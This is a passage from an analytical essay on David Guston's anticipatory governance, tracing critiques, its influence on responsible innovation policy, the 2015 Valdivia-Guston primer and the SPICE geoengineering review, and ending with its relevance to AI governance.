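Guston had replied to this criticism in 2013. In a passage that Nordmann quotes, he warned that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future to concentrate on the present may help perpetuate present injustices. As Nordmann describes the dispute, Guston thinks we exercise our freedom when we try to anticipate the future, while Nordmann thinks we give in to technology by doing so. Neither offers evidence, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would settle the dispute.

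The citizens' forum seems a better reply to Nordmann than the ostrich. Participants could say whether they wanted a brain chip without believing that anyone would ever make one, so they may have been doing what Nordmann recommends. By the end, they opposed four of the five enhancements in the survey, which counts against the worry that such scenes make people feel they must accept whatever is coming.

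His charge of paternalism is harder to dismiss, but it applies to more than foresight. A government that funds brain implants today shapes the lives of later generations whether or not it thinks about them first. His fracking example is weak because he gives no reason to believe that assessors would have noticed fracking sooner if they had written fewer scenarios. And if a scene's plausibility doesn't matter, as his alternative assumes, there is no obvious reason to spend a month discussing brain chips instead of time machines.

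In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston responded to the broader criticisms that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that social scientists who work so closely with researchers become complicit in their hubris. He concluded that bringing in people who previously had no say may not fully solve the problem of governing technology, but can help turn technology towards more humane ends.

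Much of the field deserved the complaint about indistinctness. In *Specificity and Engagement*, Shumpert, Wolfe and colleagues (2014) surveyed writing from 2003 to 2010 on the ethical and social issues of nanotechnology, and found that it did not link those issues to particular kinds of nanotechnology or to their uses. They thought this made it less useful to the scientists it was supposed to reach. The Arizona centre has a good answer to the complaint, because its laboratory studies and forum dealt with specific things like detergents and implants, and the forum's participants judged each use on its merits.

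The forum also provided evidence against the idea that the public knows too little to take part. Beforehand, 58% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and a month later nearly all of them could give a considered opinion. But the participants were a few dozen paid volunteers. Cobb notes that knowledge among the general American public had hardly increased, and Guston's definition requires a capacity that extends throughout society.

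Guston's answer to the charge of complicity is the least well supported. The forum gave new people a voice, but decision-makers did not have to listen to them. The initiative that the centre was studying also funded it, and Fisher's students could work only in laboratories that let them in. Fisher and Guston report that scientists generally found the resulting changes productive. That may be because the method works, or because the visitors seldom asked for anything unwelcome. A laboratory that gave up a promising line of research for the public's sake would be much stronger evidence. The closest example is the researcher who stopped putting nanomaterials in the rubbish, which brought him only a delay and no answer.

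## Uptake in responsible innovation and the governance of AI

In 2010 Guston cited the Nature commentary for the components of anticipatory governance, alongside a longer handbook chapter he had written with three colleagues. The following year he included it in a list of five resources at the end of a conference talk. At least one paper from well outside his circle cites it too. *Nanotechnology and Innovation* (2013), on high-tech clusters in Greece, misspells the title as "No just a jumbo scrimpt" and misdates it to 2010.

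The commentary had little visible influence on responsible innovation, the movement to govern innovation by its purposes and social effects as well as its profits and risks. *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012), one of the movement's early statements, credited Guston for his work on commercialised universities, real-time technology assessment and nanotechnology, but did not cite the commentary. Valdivia and Guston (2015) did not cite it either in *Responsible innovation*, although they were explaining innovation policy to policymakers and cited six other works that Guston had written or co-written.

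Guston's wider work has had far more attention. Scopus, a database of academic publications, has counted 426 citations of *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* and 639 of *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, a book chapter he and Fisher wrote with Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues. Citations show only that other academics noticed a text. REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, is better evidence of influence because it lists that chapter among the publications behind a framework that affected policy.

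### From nanotechnology to European policy

Rip (2014), in *The past and future of RRI*, traces responsible research and innovation to the early 2000s, when critics worried about what nanotechnology might do and its promoters worried that the public would resist it as it had resisted biotechnology. The promoters resolved to do it right this time, with better communication and talk of "responsible development". Some people hoped to change the technology to suit the public, while others hoped mainly that the public would accept it.

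Both hopes were present when the European Commission took up the idea. In May 2011 it brought experts to Brussels, where a senior research official, Octavi Quintana, asked them to help define responsible research and innovation. Quintana wanted to involve civil society early "to avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards". A week later, at a workshop in London, another official announced that the Commission would fund research on the concept and set up an expert group. The Commission had thus committed itself to the term before its meaning was settled, and by the next year the commissioner Máire Geoghegan-Quinn was presenting it as a way to support Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, and economic recovery.

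René von Schomberg, who worked for the European Commission, defined responsible innovation as a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to each other to make innovations ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. He based his standard of what is desirable on the EU's treaties, whose aims include growth, jobs, competitiveness and a good environment. Owen and colleagues observed that these aims can conflict and that ranking them is a political choice. The environmental group WWF, for instance, would direct innovation towards wholly renewable energy by 2050 and steep cuts in the use of natural resources, while a finance minister could cite the same treaties in support of other priorities.

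Owen and his co-authors proposed a framework that asks researchers and funders to anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on its purposes, and open both to public deliberation. They admitted that each of these was familiar, but thought responsible innovation added responsiveness, meaning that institutions should tie the other three to actual decisions. They complained that decades of citizens' juries and consensus conferences had too often been separate from policymaking. The American citizens' forum of 2008 had the same problem. They preferred arrangements like the one at Britain's Alzheimer's Society, where some 200 carers and people with dementia help set research priorities, rank grant applications and sit on selection panels, which gives them a say over funding that the forum's participants never had.

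In the framework, Guston's foresight became anticipation and his engagement became deliberation. His third activity, integration, lost its separate place, although Owen and colleagues mention Fisher's laboratory studies as one way of being responsive. This changed the emphasis, because integration was the part of Guston's programme that reached the people doing the research.

Anticipatory governance is a root of several policy frameworks, including one that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted, though Valdivia and Guston call it "the root". Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, whom that council helped to fund, placed it alongside Dutch technology assessment, older work on public engagement and earlier European efforts to join social and technical research. *Governing beyond the project*, a study of European, American and British research funders, likewise treats anticipatory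 governance and real-time technology assessment as two of several terms for similar ideas. Funders took up the shared ideas, and it is now hard to say with confidence which part came from Arizona.

### The 2015 primer

Walter Valdivia, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote the primer with Guston for American policymakers. They place responsible innovation between the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation. The version of the precautionary principle they quote, from a UNESCO commission, says people should act to avoid or reduce morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends permissionless innovation because he thinks regulating in advance is often inefficient, sometimes dangerous, and likely to slow growth. Valdivia and Guston agree with Thierer that markets organize innovation well, but they object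 that markets do not account for many of its social costs.

Responsible innovation is not quite a midpoint between precaution and permissionless innovation, though. Both of those give an official a rule to follow when nobody knows whether a product is harmful. Valdivia and Guston describe how people should think and talk beforehand, but say much less about whose view should prevail if they still disagree.

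Their five characteristics of responsible innovation are anticipation, reflexivity, deliberation, inclusiveness and responsiveness. Anticipation means preparing without predicting, as in Guston's earlier work. Valdivia and Guston add a reason to distrust forecasts, which is that an important technology may change the society the forecaster assumed would stay the same. Reflexivity means that an organization should question both its aims and how it judges its own success. Because it has blind spots, it also needs to deliberate with outsiders. In practice, inclusiveness means getting all the relevant views represented, since many of the people affected won't have the time or inclination to attend.

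Valdivia and Guston's model for responsiveness is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which makes federal agencies publish proposed rules and invite comments. Agencies don't have to change a rule in response, but they often do. Valdivia and Guston would encourage companies to put major research programmes out for similar comment, also without being bound by the result. The comparison is flawed because, by their own account, agencies listen partly to protect themselves from court challenges, and a company that consults voluntarily has no such reason. They do concede another problem, that such consultations can favour well-organized and well-funded groups.

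The primer's most useful idea for deciding when government should step in is public value failure, which Valdivia and Guston take from the public policy scholar Barry Bozeman. Economists generally accept that government may intervene when a market fails, for example when a factory doesn't pay for the harm its smoke does to neighbours. Bozeman's concept covers cases where the market works but innovation still falls short on values most people hold, such as safety, privacy and choice.

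Their main example is privacy. Americans were outraged when Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting data about their communications, but much less so about businesses that collect personal data to target advertising. Neither changed how people behaved online. People may not value their privacy very much, or they may value it but be unable to protect it by acting alone. Only the second is a public value failure, and we can't tell from the example which is true. Their other examples are weaker. They say that rear-view cameras make drivers stop turning round to look, and that the abundance of phone apps makes choosing harder, but they give no accident figures for the cameras, and difficulty choosing an app hardly justifies government action.

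A better example comes up later in the primer, where Valdivia and Guston don't use the term. Economists justify public funding of research by calling knowledge a public good, which anyone can use without using it up and which firms therefore underproduce. Yet the government largely lets the market decide which of the resulting discoveries to develop. A discovery that would help many people but make little money can then go unused, even though every firm involved has behaved sensibly. Valdivia and Guston want new mechanisms to develop such discoveries.

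The rest of their programme is deliberately modest. They repeat Guston's call for Centers for Responsible Innovation at universities and extend it to national laboratories. But universities carried out only about 14 percent of American research and development in 2012, and business 70 percent, so the proposals for industry matter more. They would make responsible innovation part of corporate social responsibility, which companies already practise or say they practise. A nanotechnology firm might pay independent consultants to conduct its safety studies and open those studies to outside peer review. It might also publish the results or consult the public early about products such as human enhancements. The government could let firms count the cost of public consultations towards the research tax credit.

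Valdivia and Guston mainly ask government for better accountability and coordination. They reject demands that every grant show an economic return, because a single project contributes to growth only as part of a larger body of knowledge. In exchange, they want scientists to stop treating outside concerns as an attack. They also promise not to disturb the political bargain behind current policy, which rests on federal research money, strong patents and tax breaks.

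This caution makes the programme easier to adopt, but it leaves some public value failures unaddressed. Valdivia and Guston expect companies to consider wider values only when they see a benefit in doing so. Public value failure is by definition a problem that remains when firms follow market signals successfully, so it is most likely to occur where they see no such benefit. They report that when the Environmental Protection Agency asked firms for information about nanoscale materials, older and larger companies were more likely than start-ups to volunteer it. The start-ups, which may be doing the newest work, had more reason to keep quiet.

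### Does responsible innovation slow innovation down?

Valdivia and Guston say that their proposals "do not seek to slow down innovation" because they expand the options open to researchers and businesses. This happened in Fisher's project, where a detergent researcher's conversations with a social scientist led to a better experiment, but the primer's own leading example went differently.

In the SPICE project, British researchers planned to test equipment for spraying water high in the air. The long-term aim was to learn whether reflective particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet. The UK research councils that funded the project also funded a "stage-gate" review, a procedure companies use to decide whether a product can move to the next stage of development. In September 2011 the reviewers found that the team had met two of their five criteria, by identifying acceptable risks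 and complying with regulations. They also found that the team had not yet done enough to explain the project's aims to the public, to describe future impacts and how to assess them, or to understand what interested groups thought. They recommended postponing the test.

Before the review came out, the team announced that the experiment was imminent. Fifty campaign groups demanded its cancellation, and it emerged that a team member had applied for a patent on technology to be used in the test. The researchers gave up on the experiment.

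The test met the ordinary standards of safety and law, but the criteria specific to responsible innovation held it back, so responsible innovation did slow this research. Valdivia and Guston reply that if the team had been less hasty and had followed the review's advice, it is "not altogether improbable" that the test would eventually have gone ahead. That may be right, since protest and the patent did more damage than the review. But it is a guess, and the test would still have been delayed.

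Owen and colleagues present the same case as a success, because the framework materially influenced decisions about geoengineering research in Britain. Their reading seems more persuasive, since researchers would have little reason to take seriously a review that could never postpone anything. Advocates would do better to admit that responsible innovation sometimes delays research and to argue that the delay is worthwhile. That argument is a good one in this case. Spraying a little water is harmless, but the spraying was meant to serve a plan to alter the climate, and the public had every reason to ask about that plan.

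### Two objections

People who helped build the field were among the first to call it vague. The abstract of the chapter Guston co-wrote opens with the statement that responsible innovation lacks definition and clarity, in concept and in practice. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe noted that the idea is hard to argue against because few people would defend irresponsible innovation. They feared that it would become a new label for business as usual, or a way to reduce public resistance to policies that officials had already chosen.

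Rip gives an example of how the language of responsibility can be stretched to justify developing a technology as fast as possible. In 2004 Philip Bond, an American commerce official, told a workshop on "responsible nanotechnology development" that nanotechnology's potential benefits were so great that trying to halt it would be unethical.

Rip answers the charge by saying that responsible innovation is itself an innovation and, like others, starts out open-ended. He thinks it reopens the question of who should be responsible for what in science, and he cites Jerome Ravetz's old aphorism that "Scientists take credit for penicillin, but Society takes the blame for the Bomb." As institutions adopt the idea, they will narrow it into rules and procedures. Only some of that narrowing will be productive, so people should regularly check what has been lost. The SPICE review partly supports him,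 because its five criteria were definite enough for a project to fail three of them, though it took a funder with power over the project to make them definite. Rip also warns that codes of conduct depend on campaigners having the time and will to hold scientists and companies to account, and many campaigners are already tired of being consulted.

The second objection, made by Laatsit and colleagues in 2025, is that innovation policy can do only so much about societal challenges. A government that wants to cut emissions can pay for research on batteries, but what people drive also depends on fuel taxes, roads and where they live. Valdivia and Guston had partly accepted this ten years earlier, when they argued that innovation policy succeeds only in coordination with tax, trade, education, immigration and regulatory policy, and complained that policymakers had done little to coordinate them.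 Guston can also reply that he was mostly asking for something narrower. Innovation policy may be unable to solve the problems of an ageing society, but the people who fund a new medical device can still ask who will be able to afford it. The objection has more force against Horizon 2020, which promised to tackle climate change, ageing and food security through research and innovation.

American politics has also limited the uptake of responsible innovation. Guston and a graduate researcher, Tess Doezema, spent three years studying how US scientists and government agencies understand responsibility. The university's ASU News reported on the work in 2019 under the headline *Political developments complicate efforts in responsible innovation*.

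### Artificial intelligence

Guston's clearest link to the governance of AI is through his student Miles Brundage. Brundage's 2019 dissertation at Arizona State University, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Guston chaired, used the standards of responsible innovation to judge existing efforts to govern AI. Brundage also tried three methods for making those efforts more anticipatory and reflexive: drawing on expert judgment, writing scenarios and building formal models. The dissertation uses Guston's concept as well as his vocabulary, though it was written before most people had used a chatbot.

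Later writers on AI often take terms such as "responsible innovation" from sources other than Guston. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, uses the OECD's definition of responsible innovation as trustworthy technology development that is guided by democratic values, responsive to social needs and accountable to society. The paper calls this a "novel concept", but Owen and colleagues had found the term in academic work from 2003, and Guston was using it soon afterwards.

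The paper finds the same principles in the EU's AI Act and in a since-revoked US executive order, which said that promoting responsible innovation would help America lead in AI. It argues that strict governance can coexist with innovation and even improve it, then goes further and treats "innovation" as a synonym for "responsible innovation". This makes the argument too easy, because if a harmful AI system doesn't count as innovation, no rule against harmful systems can hold innovation back, whatever its practical effects. A case like SPICE could at least test Valdivia and Guston's claim about speed.

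*Discovery as public infrastructure*, a recent article on the relationship between science and the state, argues that anticipatory governance of AI, autonomous laboratories, biotechnology and quantum technologies must begin before deployment. It too uses the OECD's model, which has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. This model overlaps considerably with Guston's. Both call for acting early and involving the people affected, and strategic intelligence partly serves the purpose of foresight. But the OECD's list has no counterpart to integration, and it emphasizes regulation and diplomacy, which for Guston were only two tools among many. Agile regulation and treaties are the work of governments, whereas Guston wanted the capacity for anticipatory governance to extend throughout society.

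The missing element is a serious loss for AI and is hard to restore. Companies build the leading AI models, so conditions on federal grants do not reach most of the work, and social scientists can sit in on decisions only if the company agrees. That leaves the primer's proposals for industry, which were voluntary. Guston's definition also applies only while management "is still possible". It is too late to act early on AI systems that millions of people already use, but companies can still do so for systems they have not yet released.

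The article also describes how fragile public funding for such work has become. Since early 2025, the US government has terminated hundreds of active grants from the National Science Foundation, which funded Guston's nanotechnology centre. Because this funding can end within a week, it is hard to sustain a capacity that takes a decade to build.

Guston has been addressing that situation more directly than he has addressed AI. At an event in Washington on 8 October 2025, reported in ASU News' *Rethinking research impact* (2025), he spoke of an "avalanche" of calls for a new social contract for science since the change of administration. His book *Between Politics and Science* (2000) analysed the old contract, under which the government paid generously and largely left scientists to govern themselves. He now proposes changing how people think about the impact of university research. According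 to Horizons' *It's not just meteorites that have a big impact*, he objects to picturing an important patent or a new law as a meteorite that hits a planet and changes everything. He wants researchers to be open about the assumptions behind their work and findings. That would give a truer picture of how research affects people, but funders choosing between projects will still want something easy to count, such as patents.
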